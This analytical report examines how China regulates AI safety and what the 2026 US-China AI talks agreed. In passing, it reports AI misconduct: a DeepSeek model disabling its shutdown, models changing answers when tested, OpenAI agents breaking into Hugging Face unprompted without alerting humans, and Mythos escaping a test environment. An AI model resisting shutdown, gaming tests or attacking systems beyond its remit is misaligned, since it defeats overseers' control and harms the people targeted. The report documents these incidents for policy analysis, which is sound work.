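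American security companies have reported that Kimi models went online without permission or gave out dangerous biological information. These companies sell protection against such behavior, so they have an interest in finding it, but the government test results are consistent with their reports.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Chinese startup that grew out of Tsinghua University, published a report on whether DeepSeek's latest lightweight model would escape control or manipulate people. The startup found a "clear safety improvement" over earlier DeepSeek models. But when testers warned the model that it was about to be shut down without clearly telling it how to respond, it sometimes disabled the shutdown to finish its work.

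Framework 3.0 describes the same behavior as a problem reported across the industry, and Fangcun found it only in some cases, so the finding does not make DeepSeek's model unusually dangerous. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, also warned that advanced models can detect when someone is testing them and may change their answers. Good test results are therefore less reassuring than they look, for both American and Chinese models.

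Concordia AI tracks the trend with a platform that evaluates frontier models. Its reports, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, show that safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen several-fold and that more than one model had crossed a key threshold. Such an index can rise because models become more capable, even if their developers are no more careless than before, but the rise still means that safeguards have not kept up with capability.

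### Why companies do not do more

It is less convincing now than in 2024 to argue, as some people in the industry do, that elaborate precautions would be premature because Chinese models are not yet capable enough to go rogue. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models, on agentic tasks, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that some Chinese models can already "cause some real trouble". ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States. If so, a company that waits until its models reach today's American level has only about that long to prepare.

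Scarce computing power is a better excuse for neglecting safety research than for neglecting testing. Chinese companies have far fewer chips than their American rivals, and research on making models safer uses chips that could be training the next model. Sheehan adds that research on frontier safety is a newer field in China. But checking a finished model usually takes much less computing power than training it, and Fangcun, a startup, managed to test DeepSeek's. A shortage of chips also can't explain why a company would not disclose tests it has already run.

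Chinese laboratories are probably silent because, as Chan says, they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" when many foreign customers already distrust them. Li of Fangcun thinks DeepSeek now does much more safety work than it announces. If Li is right, outsiders who judge Chinese companies by what they publish will underestimate their safety work.

The same silence can also hide accidents. The public knows about OpenAI's rogue agents partly because OpenAI admitted what they had done. Tencent commented on its own agents in October only after an outside team said it had detected a "fleet" of them seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. The small number of known Chinese incidents is therefore poor evidence that few have happened.

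Companies also have limited staff, and regulators have given them a strong reason to focus on content, since a company cannot launch its chatbot if it neglects political questions but may face no penalty for neglecting biological weapons. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, 16 Chinese companies did make safety commitments much like those that developers from around the world had made in Seoul, but these were voluntary.

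Open-weight release makes other weaknesses harder to fix. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard quickly. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot update every copy. Framework 3.0 acknowledges both problems. It also criticizes closed models, whose safety systems are hard for outsiders to inspect.

Beijing has so far let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 openly, and Tech Policy Press infers from this that officials did not consider the risk of any of the three releases unacceptable. Open models bring China influence as well as customers. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

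Some companies have become more careful on their own. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot has curbed Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that ByteDance has set up a safety department. It is too early to tell whether these precautions will last, particularly if a competitor skips them and gains users.

Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases. Judging by how China handled COVID-19, she expects the government would then close itself off rather than tell other countries what had happened.

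## What has made Chinese officials take AI risks seriously before

Schaefer's prediction that a major incident would change Beijing's mind is hard to test in advance. But Chinese officials have already come to worry about unemployment from AI, a risk they used to dismiss, and in 2026 American AI gave them two more reasons for alarm. The evidence that events caused the official response is fairly good for unemployment and weaker for the other two cases.

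### Jobs and the Wuhan robotaxis

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs rose from sixth in 2024 to second in 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan does not give the rank of catastrophic risk, which was also on the list, but in 2026 it was third at best and far behind the top two.

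Only about 12 people took part, and Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". The participants inform regulation and company policy, but they are not a representative sample and may not have said what they really think. If the overall order came from averaging their answers, one person moving jobs from sixth place to first would shift the average position of jobs by less than half a place. One or two people changing their minds therefore probably doesn't explain the jump, though a different mix of participants could. A ranking also shows only relative concern, so everyone might have worried more about catastrophe in 2026 than in 2024 and still have put jobs above it.

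Sheehan trusts the result more because it matches what he sees in policy documents and state media. He thinks officials had overlooked the danger to jobs because of their own experience. China's output per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and an official who is now 60 had seen repeated upheavals leave most people better off.

The dispute that changed this began in 2024, when Baidu was rolling out robotaxis in Wuhan. Taxi drivers were already losing income to ride-hailing apps. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, meaning their livelihoods. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing, but people online focused on the part about robotaxis. A couple of weeks later a Baidu car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument became a top trending topic on Chinese social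 media.

Someone also told Sheehan that drivers had staged a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and canceling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He has found no record of it. The story may be a rumor, or censors may have removed the evidence. A strike would help explain why such a small dispute mattered so much, because the Party watches closely for collective action over money.

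Several influential policy people told Sheehan, independently and at different times, that the Wuhan dispute had made officials take job losses seriously. Most claims about Chinese policymaking have weaker evidence. But these accounts depend on memory, and people may remember a vivid story more easily than a gradual change of mood. Officials also had other reasons to worry, because the job market had been poor since the COVID lockdowns ended in late 2022.

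The policies came slowly and are mostly mild. The State Council called for "employment risk assessments" of AI applications in the AI Plus plan of August 2025, 14 months after the taxi company's letter. A standards group soon added guidance on carrying out the assessments, but they are voluntary for companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labor, whereas the version published a year earlier referred vaguely to changing views on employment. The labor ministry promised new policy documents in January 2026 but had published none two months later.

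An arbitrator in Beijing took the toughest step, ruling that a company breaks labor law if it fires someone because AI can now do the job. The city's labor bureau publicized the case, and Xinhua defended the reasoning in a commentary. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow layoffs and gain time.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and 99% of them still had no defense on the day of the announcement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic gave a limited version to a small group of mostly American organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems first. The group, called Project Glasswing, included no Chinese company.

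Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's account and wrote about it with grudging respect, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. An anonymous security researcher joked that half of his profession should jump into a river, then explained that the model lowered the skill needed for a cyberattack. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC warned that Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws. Members of Glasswing could learn about those flaws and fix them, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own.

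Chinese readers therefore learned on the same day that there was a new danger and that they were excluded from the defense against it, and they drew different conclusions. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited Mythos in its essay calling for American-Chinese leadership on AI governance. Three weeks later, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026), a director at the same institute, took Mythos mainly as proof of American "technological hegemony" and a reason for China to become self-reliant.

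Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, likened the Mythos model to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and concluded that China must build its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. His company would presumably benefit from such a program, but Chinese officials reached the same conclusion and pressed domestic companies to match Mythos.

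What those officials feared is less clear. In May, Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that some of his contacts said officials saw Mythos as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years, while others said officials seemed "pretty shook". According to The Next Web, Bloomberg later reported that officials in Beijing saw the model as a possible weapon against China and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it at all.

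At a Track 2 meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. American officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. If that is right, someone in the Chinese government took the model's abilities seriously. But a government may want a hacking tool to use it as well as to defend against it.

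Chinese officials were concerned about loss of control before Mythos, since Xi had mentioned technology getting out of control in January. In September 2025, people involved in drafting Framework 2.0 told Sheehan that such risks were on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about them. Mythos may have helped them decide. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the economic planning commission, promised to "strengthen prevention" of AI risks and explore cooperation in overseeing AI. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

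Those limits would not necessarily show concern about safety. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, thinks China's security agencies would simply not want to share a powerful hacking tool with foreigners. Beijing also kept allowing open releases of strong models after April. So the evidence that Mythos changed what Beijing requires at home is only suggestive.

The evidence is stronger that Mythos helped reopen the talks, mainly by alarming Washington. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, said Trump's officials had mocked AI safety until Anthropic briefed them on the model. On 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for the May summit. The Chinese Foreign Ministry still had "no information available" on 7 May, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.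 Sheehan, who had no inside information, also thought the Americans were the ones pushing the subject.

Beijing had raised AI as an area for cooperation in October 2025, six months before Mythos, so it probably needed less persuading. Just before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

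Gewirtz remembers a similar willingness under Biden. Chinese officials showed little interest in the subject at first, but agreed to discuss it once they saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that they would give up little by talking. Beijing can therefore agree to talks about AI without being especially afraid of the technology.

Fear of a model like Mythos does not necessarily lead to restraint either. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that the US National Security Agency was already testing Mythos, and that Anthropic had accused Beijing of using another Anthropic model to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Neither government could easily ask the other to give up abilities that it was exploring itself.

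### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack the company. They cooperated with one another, and none alerted a human, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.

Chinese coverage focused on how Hugging Face responded to the attack. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an attacker from a defender, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. The staff then used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said the model had helped them contain the attack very quickly. But they probably used it mostly to investigate afterward, according to ChinaTalk, which cites the podcaster Dwarkesh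 Patel. Patel read the published investigations and found no evidence that open models had done much to stop the attack in progress.

Chinese state media preferred the version of events more flattering to China. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published on 23 July, cited experts who complained of Western bias against Chinese models and said that blocking technology could not solve global AI risks. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted a hashtag about OpenAI losing control of its model. ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order any of this, since Chinese editors know that patriotic stories attract readers.

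Chinese security specialists were more interested in the agents. Zhou Hongyi pointed out a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in on the next attempt. He said the main lesson for China was "not simply that domestic models beat American ones". He wanted companies to restrict what their agents can reach and cut them off at the first sign of abnormal behavior. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised treating every agent as a possible insider threat.

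Official coverage became more sober after 26 August, when OpenAI and a team of independent safety researchers published detailed reports on the incident, with Chinese translations. Three days later, *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, published a long, neutral article that drew on both reports. It focused on how to detect such behavior in time and how to stop groups of agents from making it worse. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state newspaper gave so much space to an accident that had little to do with China, but noted that the article proposed no policies.

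On 30 August a CCTV channel that often conveys Beijing's views published the post that set out China's conditions for talks. Most of the post attacked Anthropic. Its author wrote of an "American disease", in which technology leaders use their belief in AGI and democracy to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley.

Beijing therefore took the break-in both as a warning about AI and as a sign of American companies' failings. The best evidence that regulators took the warning seriously is version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. In the passages MIRI cites, the drafters treated escapes from containment as a problem with AI in general, not with American AI in particular. But they publish a version every September, so the break-in probably affected what they wrote more than their decision to write it. The break-in is unlikely to have prompted Xi's Shanghai speech, which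 he gave six days before the Global Times article.

### Visible harm at home

The Wuhan dispute suggests that Chinese officials respond most readily to trouble inside China. Sheehan gives two earlier examples. A viral magazine story shaped China's first AI regulation, on recommendation algorithms, and online arguments about face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes. He thinks the government learns quickly what makes people angry because it censors the internet closely.

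Officials can move faster when AI threatens the state's own computers. In March 2026 Chinese users and companies rushed to install OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. Within about a week, government agencies and state-owned companies were warning their staff not to install it, for fear of leaked data and accidental deletions, according to Claw Times, which cites Reuters. It is clearer here than in Wuhan that the danger prompted the response, but responding was also much easier, since the agencies only had to tell their employees to stop using a program.

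Kyle Chan argues that China will act on AI safety only when it becomes a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy about a decade ago. If he is right, the Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to have much effect on Chinese officials because it happened outside China.

If officials take AI risks seriously only after harm at home, they might act too late. A city's officials can take 14 months to respond to a dispute over robotaxis without catastrophe, but the first serious loss of control might leave no time to learn from it. Officials may also respond to public fear by trying to calm it. During the OpenClaw craze, *Science and Technology Daily* stated in a headline that AI must be controllable and "Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable".

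An accident inside China could also worsen relations with the United States. Officials who already see Mythos as a possible weapon might mistake a malfunction for an attack, as Xiao fears. They might then retaliate or build stronger models for defense, and neither would make cooperation on safety easier.

### Threats to social order and Party rule

The Center for American Progress hopes that self-preservation will lead the Chinese Communist Party to take AI risks seriously, since the Party mainly wants to stay in power and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The think tank also suspects that Chinese leaders see American laboratories, which release models under heavy pressure from competitors and investors, as more dangerous than their own. If so, Beijing would have a selfish reason to find out how Washington controls its companies.

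This argument is attractive because it does not require Chinese leaders to care about humanity or trust the United States. It also fits Gewirtz's view that the Party under Xi plans for catastrophic worst cases more than any other government he can think of. But the Center for American Progress infers what the leaders think from their general behavior, and cites no Chinese statement that an AI could bring down the Party.

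Even if Chinese leaders have this fear, it may not lead to restraint. If they think the danger comes from an American laboratory, slowing Chinese ones would do little to reduce it, and they might spend on defenses instead. The Party also depends on technology for surveillance and censorship, so it has reasons to want AI that is more capable as well as safer.

Sheehan thinks the Party deals with a new technology in three stages, which he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, it first cracked down on influential online voices, then encouraged online businesses through Internet Plus, and only later passed laws on privacy and monopolies. AI has followed the same path so far, from rules on speech to AI Plus, and Sheehan thinks the Party is only beginning to govern AI's other effects. By this account, the Party addresses political threats first and turns to dangers such as cyberattacks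 only once it feels that it has speech under control and growth under way.

The kind of threat may also affect how seriously Chinese officials take AI risks. American officials often warn about terrorists with AI-designed weapons. Sheehan suggested that this argument is weak in Beijing because Chinese leaders feel under siege from the United States rather than from foreign terrorists. He called this idea "half-baked", and Gewirtz and Schneider both told him it was wrong. Gewirtz thinks Chinese officials worried less about AI-made chemical and biological weapons because they doubted that AI added much to existing dangers. Convincing test results could change their minds if he is right, but if Sheehan is right, evidence of an attack on China itself would impress them more.

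### Warnings from trusted Chinese scientists

Concern about AI risks also appears to reach officials more slowly, through scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that worry about extreme AI risks had built up first among China's elite technical experts and was beginning to reach top policy circles. The Party's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 and the later creation of CnAISDA both fit this pattern, though Carnegie adds that safety remained secondary to economic growth.

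The scientists have kept their access since then. In early 2026 the authorities put Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in charge of a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues at a meeting in London. They warned that within a year, people with limited technical skills might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can now manage, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

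Scientists spoke first, but that does not prove they persuaded anyone. Leaders who had already decided to pay more attention to safety would also have promoted scientists who worked on it. Sheehan's exercise also casts doubt on the scientists' influence. After years of warnings from people such as Yao and Zeng, the policy insiders still ranked catastrophic risk well below unemployment, which had risen four places after a dispute about taxis.

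The scientists and engineers who understand frontier models best may have reasons to reassure the government. One ChinaTalk writer wrote that everyone with the expertise to brief officials on AI "also has a horse in the AI race". A company founder who tells leaders that the next model is too dangerous to release may lose customers, and a laboratory head who gives the same warning may lose computing power.

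### Candid disclosure by American laboratories

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks Americans can influence Beijing without waiting for an accident in China, by honestly showing "what we're observing and what we're doing about it". She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese ask questions.

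Chinese readers already pay attention to such material. In January, the popular WeChat account AI Era published a faithful and respectful summary of Amodei's essay on the dangers of advanced AI a day after the essay came out, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The *Science and Technology Daily* article is stronger evidence for Toner's view, because a ministry's newspaper moved away from the patriotic story within days of receiving a detailed account in Chinese, but a single article is still far from a change of policy.

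Disclosure can also speed up the race. Anthropic published what Mythos could do partly so that others would prepare their defenses, and Zhou Hongyi responded by calling for a Chinese version. Laboratories could reduce this risk by saying more about how a model evaded control and less about how well it can hack, but a description of an escape usually reveals something about the model's abilities.

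Chinese officials may care more about an AI lab's politics than about its openness about risks. In April Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment, and four months later the CCTV channel portrayed the company as a tool of Washington's AI arms race. Anthropic supports chip controls, which gives Chinese readers an obvious reason to suspect its warnings. Xiao of Tsinghua adds that distrust has spread to the company's products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using it.

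Suspicious readers may find a disclosure more convincing if it comes from someone other than the company. Independent investigators wrote one of the August reports on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own report included embarrassing details that it had little to gain from disclosing. Chinese companies have not yet offered Americans anything comparable. Before the May summit, Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents. Both sides might report accidents more readily over such a line if they expected the details to stay out of the press.

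## What the talks of 2026 agreed

In September both governments promised in writing to set up an incident channel, a step toward the hotline Kwan Yee Ng had suggested. That promise and an agreement to hold a regular dialogue are the firmest results of the year's talks. American officials announced much more in November, but Chinese officials have confirmed only part of it.

### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, and Beijing announced the agreement, Geopolitechs reported at the time. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dealt mainly with economic ties, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

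The two governments' accounts of that summit also differed on matters other than AI. The White House claimed that both presidents had agreed that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon" and shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. But each side later adopted some of the other's language. The White House used Beijing's phrase about a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and added that it should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese were using both words, preceded by "respect". They had also accepted a milder understanding on Iran, that it should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

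This history helps in judging the claims about AI. Officials have probably negotiated any phrase that appears in both governments' texts. When only one government publishes a phrase, that government may have exaggerated, or the other may not yet be ready to put it in writing.

### New York, 20 September

Four months passed before officials announced any talks under the new dialogue. On 20 September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for several hours in New York to discuss AI, trade and investment, The Business Times reported. Afterward, Bessent said the two sides would set up a "US-China AI dialogue" and Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents. Bessent wanted more openness between "the number one and the number two AI powers in the world".

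Beijing was much less forthcoming. Four days later He Yadong, a spokesperson for the Commerce Ministry, described the results of the consultations, including tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. On AI, according to Global Times's account, he said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism, and he didn't mention the American proposal.

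Trump was playing the subject down too. On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi, he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump's Treasury secretary had just proposed a formal channel to Beijing.

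Trump's description of China's position was incomplete at best. In the talks that day, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He also said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He presumably had export controls in mind, among other things.

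### The two texts from Washington

The White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also includes the American list's main points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day, with AI as the seventh of eight points.

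On AI, the two lists match almost word for word. Both governments wrote that they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The match suggests that officials had worked out the wording together. They also did so quickly, since Bessent had described the channel as an American proposal only five days earlier.

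The two governments' accounts differ mainly in terminology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account used "AI" throughout and listed no such agreement. Xinhua reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about this on 26 September, said China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, which implies that they had not yet reached it.

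Trump said in November that Xi also liked the term "super intelligence." But in the Chinese account of their meeting that month, the term appears only in Trump's remarks, and Xi still speaks of AI. Chinese officials have still neither confirmed nor denied agreeing to the name. The name itself matters little, but they may respond the same way when Washington announces other agreements they do not recognize.

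Xi's visit also produced a promise that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese ministry. The ministry listed this separately from the AI channel and did not say whether the two would be connected.

### Bessent's speech in November

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" in Shenzhen, and specified that he meant testing before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had mentioned testing in the September texts. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

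At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. In that report, only Bessent talks about testing models, so the exchange of testing practices remains an American expectation. This is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, because an ambassador at an anniversary dinner has no duty to answer a proposal.

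Bessent's description of the incident channel also changed. In September he proposed it for "national security" incidents, and the two governments then agreed on a channel for AI or SI incidents of any kind. By November he was talking about "serious" incidents. A Chinese model that leaked millions of bank records might qualify under one of these descriptions but not another.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

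Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting went ahead. It lasted about an hour, and the two men also had Taiwan, Iran, farm goods and fentanyl to discuss, so they can't have gone far into the details of AI.

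China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, after drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. He says that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination", prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control". He does not mention the incident channel, model testing, military decisions or a session of the dialogue planned for November. The presidents' conversation may have served as that month's exchange, or officials may have met without publicizing it.

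Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard. The next day, at the White House, he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

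Trump said that China agreed with him both when he wanted to leave AI alone and, eight weeks later, when he wanted guardrails. Xi's published remarks barely changed in that time. Trump's statements are therefore a poor guide to what Beijing thinks, though they may well show that he changed his own mind. He had domestic reasons to do so, since technology outages in the United States had grown bad enough that he replaced the White House's cyber director.

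It is unclear how deep the change goes. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), according to VOA. He repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

### The statement on military decisions

The most important claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, in an interview with CNBC on 20 November. He worded it in at least two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that, under the presidents' agreement, people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and should not leave "major military actions" to it alone. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

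These are different commitments. Suppose an armed drone identifies a truck and fires at it without human approval. A rule about "any" military decision would require a person to take part in that one. If the rule covered only launching major operations, a general's order to begin the offensive that morning would be enough, and thousands of drones could then choose their own targets. Both countries are developing military AI, so they would probably find the narrower promise much easier to make.

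The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. He welcomed the understanding, but thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

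No published Chinese text confirms either version. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen on human control closely followed what he had said in July and September, and he did not apply it to weapons. Bessent may have taken that sentence as a military commitment. Xi may also have gone further in private, perhaps without wanting to bind his armed forces in public.

The two governments had put such a promise in writing in 2024, when both published the same sentence on nuclear weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). So the leaders had a suitable occasion for a written line on military AI and did not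 use it. Nuclear language was much easier to agree on, since the declaration "reaffirmed" something they had all said before.

For now, the military statement is best treated as an American report of a conversation. Beijing's silence does not disprove it, because Beijing was also silent about Iran in May and then published an understanding on it in September.

### What is written down and what is not

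| Subject | What American officials said | What Chinese officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed, in the September fact sheet | Agreed, in the September list |
| Incident channel | Agreed, in the September fact sheet | Agreed, in the September list |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed, in the September fact sheet | China "respects" the American wording |
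| Exchanging methods of testing models | Bessent "expects" it | Not in the September list or the Shenzhen account |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent on television | AI should stay "under human control" |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed, according to Trump | Not in the Shenzhen account |

Even the two agreed items lack detail. The governments published one sentence about the channel, which did not define an incident, name the offices that would send and receive warnings, or set an opening date. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, The Straits Times reported. The governments also did not say how often they would hold the dialogue after November, or who would attend.

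### Finance and trade officials in charge

Diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. Bessent and He Lifeng have run the 2026 talks, and they spend most of their time together on tariffs, farm goods and investment. In his November speech, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, which the presidents had created to manage commerce, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

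This arrangement has advantages. The two men know each other and meet often, and both can reach their presidents directly. He Lifeng sat in on the Shenzhen meeting, and as a vice premier he outranks the ministers whose agencies would have to supply information about an accident. The Foreign Ministry department head who led the Chinese side in Geneva had no such authority. The trade channel has also stayed open during disputes. In July, He Lifeng used a video call with Bessent to complain about new American trade curbs, and two months later they met in New York.

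The drawback is that officials now negotiate AI safety alongside everything else the two countries want from each other. Export controls were not on the AI agenda, but Roytburg reports that loosening them was among Xi's top requests for the same week, and nothing prevents officials from trading a concession on one issue for a favor on another. Global Times cites Chinese experts who expect Washington, with its transactional approach to trade, to keep using its negotiating leverage for Trump's "America First" agenda, and American skeptics say much the same about Beijing.

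The two governments have extended their tariff truce only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will apparently have to settle both the truce and the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. As of 6 December, neither government had announced any plans for AI there. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI incidents would also be fighting the trade war.

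Neither man's staff specializes in testing models. Bessent can agree that the two countries should compare testing methods, but people from CAISI and its Chinese counterparts would have to do the comparing, and the published texts do not assign anyone to it.

Bessent's position inside the administration is also uncertain. KJZZ describes a split between the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favored selling American chips to China, and Bessent, who was more hawkish. After Shenzhen, Bessent played this down and said everyone followed the president's instructions. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. That leaves little room for a bargain over chips for now, whoever leads the talks.

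### How observers judged the results

Supporters value the talks mostly for what they might lead to. CBS News reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that the hotline could be "a step in the right direction". Like Xiao, he worries that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

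George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chips, and that the two sides may build trust by starting with something easy. The record so far only partly fits his view. The two sides did make faster progress on tariffs, but they also agreed on the incident channel within days of its proposal, which suggests that the channel was one of the easy items.

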